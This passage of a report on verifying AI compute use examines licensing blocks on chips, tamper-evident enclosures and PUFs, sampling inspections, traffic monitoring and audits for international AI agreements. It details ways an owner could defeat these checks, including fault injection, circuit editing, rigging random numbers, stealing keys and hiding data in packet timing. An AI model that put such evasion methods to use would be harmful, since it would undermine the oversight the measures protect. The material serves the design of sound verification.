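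The owner could still falsify a chip's last report before switching it off, because the owner would no longer need the licence issued in response. To keep this from lowering the total, the issuer could count every licence in full until the next report gave a smaller figure. A false report would lead to another licence, which the issuer would also count in full even though no real block would accept it. If all licences had the same allowance, the owner would gain nothing.

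Petrie does not propose this scheme, which is an inference from the off-switch design. It would need an accurate counter but, unlike a SIMPL system, would not need a device faster than any simulation. Petrie does suggest that the blocks could create an audit log by attesting to the computations they controlled. Conventional attestation, however, would put a signing key back into each block.

### Getting around the blocks

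Any work a chip does without a licence is missing from the issuer's record, so an attack that defeats the off-switch also falsifies the log. The 2025 design is mainly meant to stop a secret, non-state project with about a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Its more ambitious goal is to withstand a state that attacks its own chips openly. An attacker in computer security usually has to succeed only once, but Petrie argues that here they must get past thousands of blocks on each chip without damaging it. *5 Plan A scenarios* is more doubtful, noting that it is hard to detect somebody on the other side of the world tampering with hardware they own.

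An attacker might write programs that use only the parts of the chip that no block controls. To prevent this, auditors would check that every path in the layout passes through several blocks. Fault injection could make a block skip its signature check, but blocks that run their checks at random times would be hard to disturb all at once. Making thousands of precise changes to each chip's circuits would be harder still.

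The owner could benefit even from disabling only some of the blocks. If it freed a fraction $f$ of the blocks on every chip, it could share the licences it saved with other chips. The true amount of computation could then be as high as

$$\frac{C_{\text{max}}}{1-f}.$$

If half the blocks were disabled, licences for 10,000 chips would be enough to run 20,000. The 2024 design names the chip in each licence, which would prevent this sharing if the owner couldn't change the chip's number.

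Having many blocks helps only when each one takes extra work to defeat. A mistake in their shared design would affect all 10,000. Petrie therefore recommends using several different designs on each chip, but some of these bring secrets back:

| Type of block | What stops the owner from making a licence | Secret in the block |
|---|---|---|
| Main design | Only the issuer has the private key | None |
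| Block number and counter | Only the issuer has the private key | None |
| Shared key | The block and the issuer hold the same 256-bit key | The key |
| No cryptography | The block and the issuer share 10,000 random bits | Bits that no licence has yet revealed |

In the last type, every licence must contain 50 of the secret bits, which the block chooses at random. After 100 monthly licences, up to half of the bits would be public. A forger would then have to guess about 25 bits, which could take a year at one guess per second. The secret bits could come from a PUF instead of fuses. Even if an owner extracted the secrets from these blocks, the other types would still work.

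An owner who interfered with the random number generators could reuse licences. If the owner could fix all but 32 of the 128 bits at the same values in every block, only 4.3 billion different numbers would remain. The example cluster would receive 200 million licences a day, so after 100 days the owner would have licences for about 99% of the possible numbers. The chips could then run mostly on old licences, and most of their work would be missing from the issuer's record. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness, so that the owner would have to interfere with all of them.

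If the owner could predict the numbers but not make them repeat, the log would still be complete. The owner could collect licences in advance and keep running the chips after the issuer refused to grant more, but the issuer would already have logged every licence.

### One key for every chip

Licensing moves the secret from the chips to the license issuer. The issuer can keep its private key away from the chips' owner and under guard in a hardware security module, a device built to hold keys.

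But the issuer's key is far more valuable than a single chip's key. A thief could use it to license every chip that accepts it, and none of those licences would appear in the record. The issuer couldn't fix this with a software update, because the matching public key is part of the circuit. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage.

A mathematical breakthrough that let somebody calculate the private key from the public one would be just as serious. The main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, which a large quantum computer could break, so some of the blocks would need quantum-resistant methods.

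The issuer could also lose its key, and then no chip that relied on it could ever get another licence. To guard against this, the issuer would need backups in several places, and a thief might target any of them.

Petrie suggested in 2024 that several regulators should sign each licence, for example two-thirds of an approved group. If $t$ of $n$ regulators must sign, any $t$ of them could secretly license a chip, and any $n-t+1$ could stop every chip by refusing to sign. With nine regulators and six required signatures, six could secretly license a chip and four could stop every chip. The records of any four regulators would also be enough to reconstruct the whole log, because at most three could have missed any given licence.

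The choice is harder for a treaty between only two states. If both must sign each licence, neither can secretly license its own chips and both will have complete records, but either can shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, neither can shut down the other's data centres, but each can secretly license its own chips.

The owner needs protection from the issuer too. An issuer could make up random numbers, sign licences for them and claim that the owner had asked for them. To prevent this, the owner could sign its requests with its own key, kept outside the chips. The issuer could also delete entries, so it would have to deposit hashes of its record with the other parties, just as an owner would with a log from the chip.

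### The dispute over kill switches

A licence record limits the computation only because chips stop when their licences run out, so it requires what critics call a kill switch. In August 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejected kill switches outright. According to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), the statement followed a summons from a Chinese regulator over alleged security risks in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia therefore had reason to reassure its Chinese customers as well as to oppose American proposals.

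Nvidia argued that a built-in control creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." It noted that medical scanners and air-traffic radar also use its processors. It did not object to software that users can choose to install, but compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip had a built-in way for the government to read messages, and researchers found serious flaws in it.

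Clipper is a weak comparison for licensing. Its keys gave access to private messages, whereas a stolen licensing key would let someone run chips without permission but not read the data on them. CNAS also argues that operating licences don't require secret monitoring or insecure back doors. But Petrie admits that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work, and a malicious design could do worse, as the leaked-model example shows.

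The objection about a single point of failure is stronger. With one issuer, a lost key or a long network failure could stop every chip. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, which gives the parties time to restore contact by satellite or by carrying storage devices. Requiring several signers protects against one stolen key or one dishonest regulator. Neither measure helps an owner if enough signers deliberately refuse to sign.

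The argument has since moved to Plan A, a proposed agreement that would eventually let either the United States or China halt AI chips at any time. Some critics called it a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules resemble those for medicines such as Xanax, where factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and guesses that they would raise chip prices by a few percent. This reply addresses ordinary people's privacy better than it addresses a state's worry about depending on its rival. *AI 2040*, a critique of the plan, objects that it would lock the two countries into a stalemate in which each could destroy the other's computing power, without procedures for making decisions together.

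Some people want chip licensing because it can shut chips down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) presents the CNAS proposal as a possible "ultimate kill switch" for AI systems that escape human control. Other supporters of chip controls distance themselves from kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends a chip-tracking bill by pointing out that the bill's text rules out any kill switch requirement.

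Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) noted that opponents of tracking had warned it could lead to more intrusive controls. The warning has some basis, since Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the tracking bill, now plans to propose requiring every advanced chip to verify a licence before it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Nvidia said in November 2026 it would require some overseas cloud providers to use a tool that verifies where their chips are.

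A treaty could use licences only for counting by requiring issuers to sign every properly recorded request automatically. Issuers could still refuse, but the chip's owner would notice at once. The parties could also make refusal less effective by requiring fewer signatures. If any three of nine regulators could license a chip, seven would have to refuse to block the licence. However, this would make the log less reliable, because three dishonest regulators could license chips in secret.

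## Could tampering be detected without a secret?

The owner of a chip that stores no keys can still make it miscount. A SIMPL system behind a closed path and a set of licensing blocks both rely on circuits working as designed, so neither is much use unless someone would notice tampering with those circuits.

The usual way to detect tampering relies on a secret. A protected module holds keys and erases them when someone breaks in, so each valid signature is also evidence that nobody has broken in. A chip that stores no secrets has nothing to erase, so some other evidence is needed that it is intact.

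### What the owner could do to the circuit

Fault injection needs little equipment and may leave no trace. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which a brief voltage disturbance makes an unprotected chip accept firmware the manufacturer never signed. The textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* explains that a single laser shot can corrupt a signature so that it reveals the private key. A chip that stores no secrets has no key to reveal, but a fault could still make it skip part of its count.

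If firmware does the counting, one fault at start-up could falsify every entry until the next restart. With a fixed counting circuit, the owner would have to interfere again for each entry, so falsifying the whole log of the example run would mean interfering 4.2 million times. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2025) suggest repeating important steps with random pauses in between, so that one disturbance is unlikely to affect every repetition.

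Circuit editing changes the chip permanently. It requires a focused ion beam, which many university laboratories own and which rents for about $100 an hour, according to *Tamper Resistance*. If each accelerator took ten hours, the machine time for 10,000 of them would cost $10 million, and ten machines would finish in about 14 months. A leading-edge chip would probably need better machines than $100 an hour rents, as well as skilled engineers and spare chips, since some would be ruined. Still, Ansari's view that even states could not afford to edit thousands of chips looks doubtful. A shortage of machines and experts might limit a state more than the cost would.

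Replacing components on the circuit board is much easier than altering the inside of a chip, because the parts are a hundred to a million times larger. An owner could swap a power sensor for one that always under-reports. Harrison and colleagues reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and concluded that careful design would have prevented most of them. In such designs, the chips on a board prove their identity to one another and encrypt what they send, so an attacker has to open a chip to get any further.

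That defence normally needs a key in every chip. A secret-free logger would have to go without the defence or use a separate SIMPL system for each component. This is another reason to keep the whole logging system on one piece of silicon or inside one enclosure. Simple parts such as voltage regulators can't use cryptography in any design.

Harrison and colleagues also explain why many products ignore attacks on the chip itself. Microsoft did not design the Xbox One to resist them, because opening a chip would cost an attacker more than the price of several video games. A state that wants to hide a training run has much more to gain.

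### Meshes and certified modules

A tamper-sensing mesh is a layer of fine conductive tracks around a device, with a circuit inside that detects breaks and short circuits. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, by Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, describes the mesh in one of IBM's hardware security modules. Its tracks zigzag over four layers, at most 300 micrometres apart in the most sensitive layer, and an opaque resin covers them. If a drill breaks a track, the module erases its keys. A battery must power the circuit from the day the module leaves the factory.

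FIPS 140, the American standard for such modules, has four levels. A level 4 module must detect penetration from any direction and immediately erase its secrets. It must also cope safely with abnormal temperatures and voltages, which attackers can use to cause faults. Immler and colleagues found an HP module with certificates at both level 3 and level 4. The only apparent difference was that the level 4 version also erased its keys when the temperature left a set range.

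*Tamper Resistance* describes a large gap between levels 3 and 4, and notes that experts could often break level 3 devices easily. The IBM 4758 was the first commercial product to reach level 4. The chapter's author and a group of students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking it and never found a way through the hardware. They found flaws in its banking software that let someone with access to the host computer extract keys by sending a series of permitted commands.

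Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with a level 4 rating and knew of no publicly reported break of any of them. They still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

A level 4 rating wouldn't be enough to show that a log can be trusted. The tests check how well a module protects its secrets, so a module could pass them all and still sign a false figure from a sensor outside the mesh. China also might not accept the results, because the testing laboratories hold licences from the US government, even though the latest version of the standard refers to international requirements.

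A tamper-responsive chip doesn't have to contain a secret. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could respond to a break-in by destroying itself, for example with antifuses, which are tiny gaps in the circuit that a high voltage permanently closes. The verifier would notice that the chip had stopped responding and could count the missing hours as if the chip had run at full speed.

If knowing a mesh's layout would let an attacker bypass its tracks, the layout is itself a hardware secret. So a chip protected by a mesh would be secret-free only if the mesh still worked against someone who had a complete drawing of it. Existing modules may not meet that condition. IBM's mesh has a different layout in each device and is hard to see with X-rays, and the makers of level 4 modules publish little about their defences.

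If chips destroyed themselves when they detected tampering, a false alarm would also destroy a chip that nobody had tampered with. According to *Tamper Resistance*, temperature causes the most trouble. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, and some modules that its author bought online did not work when they arrived.

### Enclosures that act as PUFs

Immler and colleagues turned the mesh into a PUF so they could do without the battery. Small manufacturing differences affect the capacitance between the mesh's tracks, or how much charge they can hold. When the power comes on, a circuit under the cover checks for broken tracks, measures the capacitances and uses them to calculate the key the system needs to decrypt its data. If someone drilled through the cover while the power was off, the capacitances would change and the key would be wrong.

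Immler and colleagues built 115 covers with ordinary flexible circuit-board technology and aimed for security comparable to level 3. The design is meant to detect holes at least 300 micrometres wide, so a narrower one might go unnoticed. They argue that even a 300-micrometre hole is of little use by itself. To open a chip's package, an attacker would probably need several such holes, or one 3 to 6 millimetres wide.

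A hole in a cover is hard to distinguish from a rise in temperature. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) analyses measurements from the same covers. Each cover gives 128 values, which vary with a standard deviation of 30 femtofarads. Electrical noise adds only 1.7 femtofarads, but warming a cover from 20 °C to 60 °C shifted most values by up to 9 femtofarads and a few by as much as 20.

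The system has to correct these errors to get the same key at any temperature, but this correction can also undo the effect of drilling. In a related design, a 300-micrometre hole destroys two tracks and removes about 80 of the mesh's 560 bits of unpredictable information. An attacker could then try to guess the missing bits, and the owner of an AI data centre has an unusual amount of computing power for doing so. If testing one guess took 1,000 operations, the example cluster could try all 2⁸⁰ possibilities in about ten years, or sooner if error correction had already filled in some of the bits.

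Garb and colleagues therefore designed a code that corrects noise, but someone who drilled through the cover would still have to guess 100 bits. At the same speed, guessing them would take the cluster ten million years. They tested the code in simulations based on the measurements.

These enclosures still depend on a secret, because anyone who could measure the capacitances could calculate the key. Petrie and Aarne also note that generating the key may take seconds, which could be too slow to stop an attack on a running chip, whereas active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. They add that an attacker might read the rebuilt key inside the running chip, as with an SRAM PUF. Immler and colleagues partly address these problems by continuing to monitor the cover while the system runs.

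Losing the key also disables a chip, but only if the chip can't work without the data that the key decrypts. Petrie and Aarne consider encrypting the firmware, but one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak an unencrypted copy that would run on every device. Such a leak matters less for logging, because a chip without its key couldn't sign log entries even if it still worked.

### Heat and repairs

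An accelerator is hard to enclose because it gives off so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. Petrie and Aarne consider two places for the enclosure's boundary. It could go between the chip and its cooler, where it would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. Or it could surround both, and heat would have to cross it. Air could pass through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path to the chip. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall.

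Broken parts may be a bigger problem, since ideally nobody would open a sealed enclosure. Meta's figures for Llama 3 imply at most 363 hardware faults in 54 days on 16,000 accelerators. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 accelerators would have up to 11 faults a year. A restart would clear some of them, and the rack could contain spare accelerators, but it might still need a repair within three years.

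If each accelerator had its own enclosure, the owner could replace a faulty one without opening the enclosure. The example cluster could still have about four faults a day, and each would give an engineer a reason to handle the hardware. *Tamper Resistance* describes the maintenance engineer as the most difficult opponent for early security modules, because the engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next.

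### A capsule with nothing to hide

Rührmair proposed certifying a circuit by covering it with a capsule, which would need no secret inside the device. The capsule is made from a Complex PUF or a SIMPL system, and a circuit inside it applies the verifier's challenges and sends back the responses. A hole would change the capsule's structure and therefore its responses, and knowing the original structure wouldn't let the owner calculate the correct responses in time.

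A test sensitive enough to detect small damage would still be sensitive to noise. Suppose a small hole changed 1% of the responses. Thirty-five separate challenges would detect it only 30% of the time, but 300 would detect it 95% of the time. If heat also changed 1% of the responses, the verifier couldn't tell whether heat or a hole was responsible. A long SIMPL chain would have the same problem, because slight warming would change its output as much as slight damage would.

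A capsule would also need an opening for the power supply, which an owner could use to cause faults. Petrie and Aarne suggest additional sensors for voltage disturbances, laser light, radiation and sudden temperature changes.

### Virtual proofs of reality

In 2015, Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues showed in *Virtual Proofs of Reality and their Physical Implementation* how to prove a physical fact over an ordinary digital connection, without a stored key or a trusted sensor. The verifier prepares an object whose responses depend on that fact, privately records some of the responses, and hands the object over. Later, the holder can give the right responses only if the claim is true.

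They first tested this with temperature, using a PUF on an FPGA as the object. They compared its responses at temperatures from 27 °C to 75 °C, in steps of 4 °C. At least 3.1% of the responses differed between any two temperatures, while at most 1.4% were unstable at a fixed temperature, so the verifier could tell the temperatures apart. However, the proof covers only the temperature of the object itself, so an owner could mislead the verifier by heating or cooling it.

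A laser shone through two silicone blocks full of glass beads makes a pattern that depends on how far apart the blocks are, so the pattern was used to prove the distance between them. In tests with five pairs of blocks, patterns from the same distance differed by 8.7% on average after the blocks were removed and put back, while patterns from different distances differed by 36.3%. The method was much less sensitive to movement along the beam than across it. A sideways shift of 0.13 millimetres changed the pattern, but a shift along the beam had to exceed 5 millimetres to have the same effect.

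The third experiment showed how to prove that an object had been destroyed. The researchers enclosed a silicone block in a gelatine shell containing more glass beads, then dissolved the shell in water. The recovered block produced nearly its original patterns, with an average difference of 10.9%, compared with 35.7% when the shell was on. A verifier with recordings from before and after the shell was added could therefore tell that the shell had been there and was now gone.

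We can infer that both optical methods could close gaps in a logging scheme. A distance proof could show that the logging unit was next to the accelerator it reported on, and not connected to an idle one elsewhere. A destruction proof could support an owner's claim that a missing accelerator no longer exists. But each experiment proves something only about the blocks, so the methods would work only if the owner couldn't separate the blocks from the accelerator without breaking them.

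In all these experiments, the verifier had a private list of responses. Rührmair and colleagues discussed replacing it with a public description, as in a SIMPL system, but did not build that version. They also suggested weapons inspections as a use, and later work has developed that idea.

### The radio fingerprint of a room

About 70% of the world's nuclear warheads are in storage and outside any existing arms control agreement, partly because inspectors can't easily monitor them. In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (2023), Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues proposed treating the whole storage room as a PUF, and named data centres as another possible use.

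The test room was a steel container 6 metres long, with empty drums in place of warheads, two antennas and 20 small mirrors that reflect radio waves. Each challenge specifies how far each mirror turns, and the response is the strength of the signal that reaches the second antenna at 100 frequencies. The inspector visits once to install the equipment, record responses to a secret list of challenges and seal the room. The inspector then sends these challenges remotely, perhaps once a minute, and compares the new responses with the recorded ones.

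Over four weeks, responses to the same challenge remained far more alike than responses to different challenges. Moving a drum by about one millimetre changed the response detectably, and moving it by 7.5 millimetres had as much effect as removing it.

An owner might learn to predict the responses. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million of them, and it failed to fool the verifier when there were 16 or more mirrors. They estimated that it would succeed against 20 mirrors with 11 million responses, which would take about eight weeks to collect. In three years, an owner could collect more than 200 million, so a data centre would need more mirrors or regular changes to the room.

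The inspector would have to return often to record a new list, because each repair that replaces an accelerator changes the room's fingerprint. The method would also miss any attack that moved nothing, such as a firmware change or a voltage fault sent through an existing cable.

The same principle could work on a smaller scale inside an accelerator's enclosure. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that uses radio waves to detect intruding objects, but it had only been tested with metal probes.

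### Seals that nobody can copy

An inspector who visits in person can use a simpler secret-free device called a unique object. Nobody can reproduce its measured fingerprint, even with the original, the measuring instrument and complete information about both. The formal definition gives an attacker one year to produce two objects with the same fingerprint as the original. A speck of paper under an electron microscope could meet this definition, and so could a transparent block with 25 tiny particles inside. A microscope can locate each particle to within a few nanometres, but no existing method can place them that precisely.

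Because nobody can make another seal with the same fingerprint, the fingerprint can be public. An inspectorate could measure a seal, sign the result with a key kept at its headquarters, and print the fingerprint and signature on the accelerator as a barcode. Years later, an inspector could measure the seal again and check the signature without going online. Neither the accelerator nor the inspector's instrument would contain a secret.

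This doesn't work remotely, because an owner could answer a request for the fingerprint by sending the published file. The inspector has to bring an instrument that both sides trust. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* explains that the host has to be sure the instrument can't leak secret information about the warhead, while the inspector has to trust its results.

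The detector in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* offers a way to satisfy both. The inspector makes several detectors that also work as optical PUFs, and records their responses before handing them over. The host can X-ray them all and take apart a few chosen at random. Inspectors of data centres could similarly bring more instruments than they need and let the owner choose some to dismantle.

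An intact seal shows that nobody has replaced the seal, but it shows that nobody has touched the chip only if every way of reaching the chip would damage the seal. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material. They acknowledge that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed.

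### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips, just as an auditor can check a random sample of records. If an owner has altered 1% of the chips, the chance of finding at least one of them among 300 is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

For the example cluster of 10,000 accelerators, the number of inspections needed depends on how much the owner wants to hide:

| Altered chips | Work they could hide in the example run | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
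|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ operations | 5 |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10²³ | 29 |
| 100 | 6 × 10²² | 294 |
| 10 | 6 × 10²¹ | 2,588 |

Hiding half the run would therefore be very risky even if inspectors checked only a handful of chips. They would need to check thousands to catch an owner who altered ten chips, but those ten could hide only a thousandth of the run.

The figures assume that an inspection recognises every altered chip. If it recognised only half of them, 300 inspections would have a 78% chance of finding at least one, and a 95% chance would take about 600. If the owner could alter chips in a way that inspections couldn't detect, no number of inspections would be enough. Harrison and colleagues found little evidence about how well tamper detection works against realistic attacks. Most researchers test their methods on examples they choose themselves, which makes the results hard to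 compare.

Inspections would also raise false alarms. If 1% of honest chips looked suspicious, 300 inspections would produce about three alarms even if the owner had tampered with none of them. The inspectors would then need a more thorough test, perhaps one that destroys the chip, before accusing anyone.

Inspectors would also have to spread out their visits, because an owner could alter chips the day after an inspection. If they checked 25 chips a month, or 300 a year, and the owner kept 1% of the chips altered all year, the chance of discovery would again be about 95%. The owner must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose, or it could replace those with sound ones.

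Seals help only if the chip was sound when the inspectors sealed it. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design of the guarantee processor, so that anyone could compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. They also suggest using FPGAs, whose regular structure may be easier to check, or putting three processors from different manufacturers in each device so that two could outvote a faulty one.

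Harack and colleagues considered it infeasible to verify a whole accelerator without destroying it, but a small logging circuit would be much easier to compare with its published design. The inspectors would still have to follow the wires from the arithmetic units to the counter, because a working counter connected to the wrong wires would give a false total. A backdoor in the shared design would be in every chip, so a sufficiently thorough scan of one chip could reveal it. The inspectors would need a large sample only to find chips altered individually. If scanning destroyed the chips, the owner would lose 3% of the cluster to a sample of 300.

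Even a perfect scan wouldn't reveal a voltage fault that lasted a millionth of a second and left the circuit unchanged. To catch that, the verifier would have to rely on sensors inside the enclosure, or compare the log with measurements taken somewhere the owner can't reach.

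## How does secret-free logging compare with other ways to verify compute use?

Measurements taken outside an accelerator might replace its log instead of only checking it. A verifier could rely on ordinary signing keys inside better enclosures, secret-free devices built into the chip, monitors outside the chip, or repeating a sample of the declared work. Outside monitors and repeated samples are the main alternatives to the designs described so far because they need no new accelerators.

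### Monitoring the cables

Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway, which hashes all traffic into and out of a data centre, for two parties that don't trust each other's chips. The verifier relies on its own processor to calculate the hashes, but the owner worries that this processor might also send out stolen data. A passive splitter, a piece of glass fibre that divides a beam of light, therefore gives the owner an exact copy of everything the verifier receives. The owner recalculates the hashes and would notice any extra data.

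An owner might hide data in parts of the traffic that nobody can recalculate, such as port numbers, sequence numbers and the exact timing of packets. The gateway overwrites these numbers with random ones and changes the timing. If one side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway uses both.

The gateway doesn't count operations, and an owner could still run an undeclared training job behind it. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop the results from leaving. Smuggling out the example run's 200-gigabyte model through a hidden channel of one megabit per second would take more than 18 days, slightly longer than the training took. At one kilobit per second, it would take about 51 years. Carrying the model out on a drive would be much faster, so guards have to watch the building. They also have to make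 sure no cable bypasses the gateway. If the owner kept the model inside and used it to serve customers, its answers would pass through the gateway, and auditors could find that the declared model doesn't produce them.

The owner also has to store the data behind every hash. A single 100-gigabit link, typical at the edge of a data centre, would produce 1.1 petabytes a day at full capacity. Cankaya and colleagues want the design to work at existing sites with 100,000 accelerators or more. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Power sensors are simpler to install, but they allow far more work to be hidden, as the earlier measurements on A100s showed.

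### Repeating a sample of the work

Hashes are evidence about compute only if someone compares the data behind them with the work the owner declared. Auditors could do this by repeating a random sample of training steps. If each step of the example run processes 10 million tokens, the run has a million steps. As with altered chips, 300 random checks would probably catch an owner who had falsified 1% of the steps. Repeating 300 steps takes 0.03% of the original computation, and three accelerators could do it in 17 days.

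The checks also require storage, because auditors need the weights from just before a step to repeat it. Saving 200 gigabytes of weights a million times would take 200 petabytes. Saving them every 100 steps would take only 2 petabytes, but the auditors would have to replay about 50 steps for each check. The 300 checks would then need 1.5% of the original computation, or 150 accelerators for 17 days. These figures follow from the sampling formula and leave out the extra data that training programs keep alongside the weights.

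The result of a repeated computation should match the original exactly, because an owner could otherwise hide changes among the rounding differences. Rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers, so the owner would have to record whatever affects that order, such as how much work the chip handled at once. An exact match can't reveal a run that the owner left out, so auditors would also need the gateway's record of traffic.

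### The case for mechanisms on the chip

Petrie and colleagues would ideally have a neutral inspector see everything and report only whether each state had kept its promises. But they think it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that all major powers would trust with such access, so they want the guarantee processor to do the inspector's job without revealing the details.

A chip can also block forbidden work, whereas a monitor can only report it. Petrie and colleagues think blocking matters most against terrorist groups that don't fear punishment and states strong enough to resist it. If several states had to sign each update to the chips' rules, they could respond to a new danger without negotiating a new treaty. The chips could also keep a trained model encrypted, so that it ran only on approved chips with its safeguards in place.

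The proposal has limits that its authors acknowledge. High physical security and sophisticated verification could take several years to develop. A chip can't detect intentions, since a search for software flaws may look the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. If rival states trusted each other enough, inspections, intelligence and rewards for whistleblowers might make the system unnecessary.

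Rivals would also have to trust the chip's design. Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider three ways to build this trust in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They could review an existing design, though a subtle weakness might survive the review. (Some people suspect the US National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in two American encryption standards.) The rivals could create a new design together and justify every choice to each other. Or each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs didn't match. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs, perhaps by putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

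### The case for working around the chip

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that "there is no need for mutually trusted chips." Each side would rely only on processors made in its own country and treat all others as untrusted, even after inspecting them.

Inspections can miss a great deal. A saboteur can change how a transistor behaves by altering the chemicals in the silicon, without adding a gate or moving a wire. A software update couldn't repair such sabotage. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, which found that none would be enough alone against a highly capable adversary.

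In Cankaya's plan, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner feeds the data behind them into an isolated group of computers inside the data centre. Each side has a small, simple machine there that it trusts, and uses fast but untrusted accelerators for the heavy arithmetic. An untrusted accelerator gets the inputs to a calculation but not the answer the owner claimed, so it can't just repeat that answer. The two sides compare their results, and only a short verdict in an agreed format leaves the isolated computers.

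Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data, might eventually replace the isolated room. One existing system, zkLLM, needs about 803 accelerator-seconds to prove a single answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. Ten accelerators could therefore prove about 1,080 answers a day, enough to show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.28% of all answers were false. Training is harder to prove, and Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for it.

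An optional memory test needs no secret in the accelerator. The verifier fills a server's memory with random data, asks for randomly chosen parts of it and times the answers. If the data fills the memory, there is no room for a hidden model. Like a SIMPL system, the test depends on timing, but it works on ordinary hardware. Reading local memory takes roughly 0.1 microseconds and fetching the same data from another server takes one or two microseconds, so the verifier's equipment would have to be very close to the server.

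Cankaya doesn't expect any of these layers to be perfect. The owner wants to stay hidden, and cheating is a bad bet if

$$p\,L > G,$$

where $p$ is the chance of detection, $L$ the cost of getting caught and $G$ the expected gain. If getting caught would cost a state ten times what it hoped to gain, any chance of detection above 10% should deter it. However, a mismatch doesn't reveal its cause, which could be cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray. If the owner can plausibly blame a malfunction, $L$ shrinks. If the verifier treats every bug as a violation, the agreement collapses. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate, but the draft doesn't specify a procedure.

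The draft also challenges the purpose of a compute log. Cankaya expects treaties to include rules about which models a state may run and what it may use them for, and total training compute reveals little about either. This objection applies equally to a secret-free log. The total would still matter under an agreement like the one War on the Rocks describes, which requires states to declare every training run above a threshold.

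### Where the two cases part

Aarne, Petrie and Cankaya would all use duplicate processors from rival makers, but they disagree about how to protect those processors. Aarne and Petrie would put them next to the accelerator in a sealed enclosure. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon build an enclosure that can be left unguarded near a highly capable opponent, and relies on guards, cameras and inspections instead. The two approaches are more similar than they appear, because Petrie and Aarne note that the enclosure could, in the extreme case, be an entire data centre.

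The better approach depends on what the states want. Chips that must refuse forbidden work, or that are scattered over many sites nobody can guard, need a mechanism built in or attached to them. Outside monitoring looks more practical for gathering evidence about a limited number of large, guarded data centres. It would miss hidden data centres, which Cankaya and colleagues exclude from their design. Chips that stop working without a licence would constrain hidden clusters too.

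A secret-free device would not settle this dispute. It would have no key for an owner to steal, but Cankaya's main objection is that neither side can be sure what the other's circuits do. That objection applies to a counter or a closed path as much as to a key store.

The routes also differ in cost. Petrie and Aarne guess that data-centre operators would typically accept 1–2% in extra costs, rising to 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong political support. Encryption alone could use up much of that allowance. They estimate that, on an H100, encrypting only the connection to the wider network would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, encrypting the fast links between accelerators about 3%, and encrypting all memory traffic about 11%.

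| | Keys in better enclosures | Secret-free devices on the chip | Monitors outside the chip | Repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it can prove** | An intact device signed this count | The real device authenticated this entry on time | What passed through the cables, or roughly how much energy the chips used | The sampled work matches the declaration |
| **What both sides must trust** | Circuit, factory, enclosure and secrecy of the key | Circuit, factory, closed path and the device's speed advantage | Physical security, cabling and simple optical parts | Physical security and the isolation of the auditing room |
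| **What could leak** | The key, or model data through a backdoor | No key, but model data through a backdoor | Customer or model data, if a monitor has a hidden channel | The sampled data, if the room isn't sealed |
| **Cost** | Petrie and Aarne aim for 1–2% in typical cases | Unknown | Cankaya wants the whole retrofit below 10%, ideally below 1% | About 0.03–1.5% of the computation in the example, plus storage and staff |
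| **Fits existing chips** | Partly, as a retrofit | No | Yes | Yes |

### How mature the mechanisms are

Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and rated each on a four-point scale:

- **Currently deployable:** a functional prototype or production system exists.
- **Near-term:** it needs engineering but no fundamental research.
- **Requires R&D:** it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.
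- **Speculative:** it is a concept without a clear way to build it.

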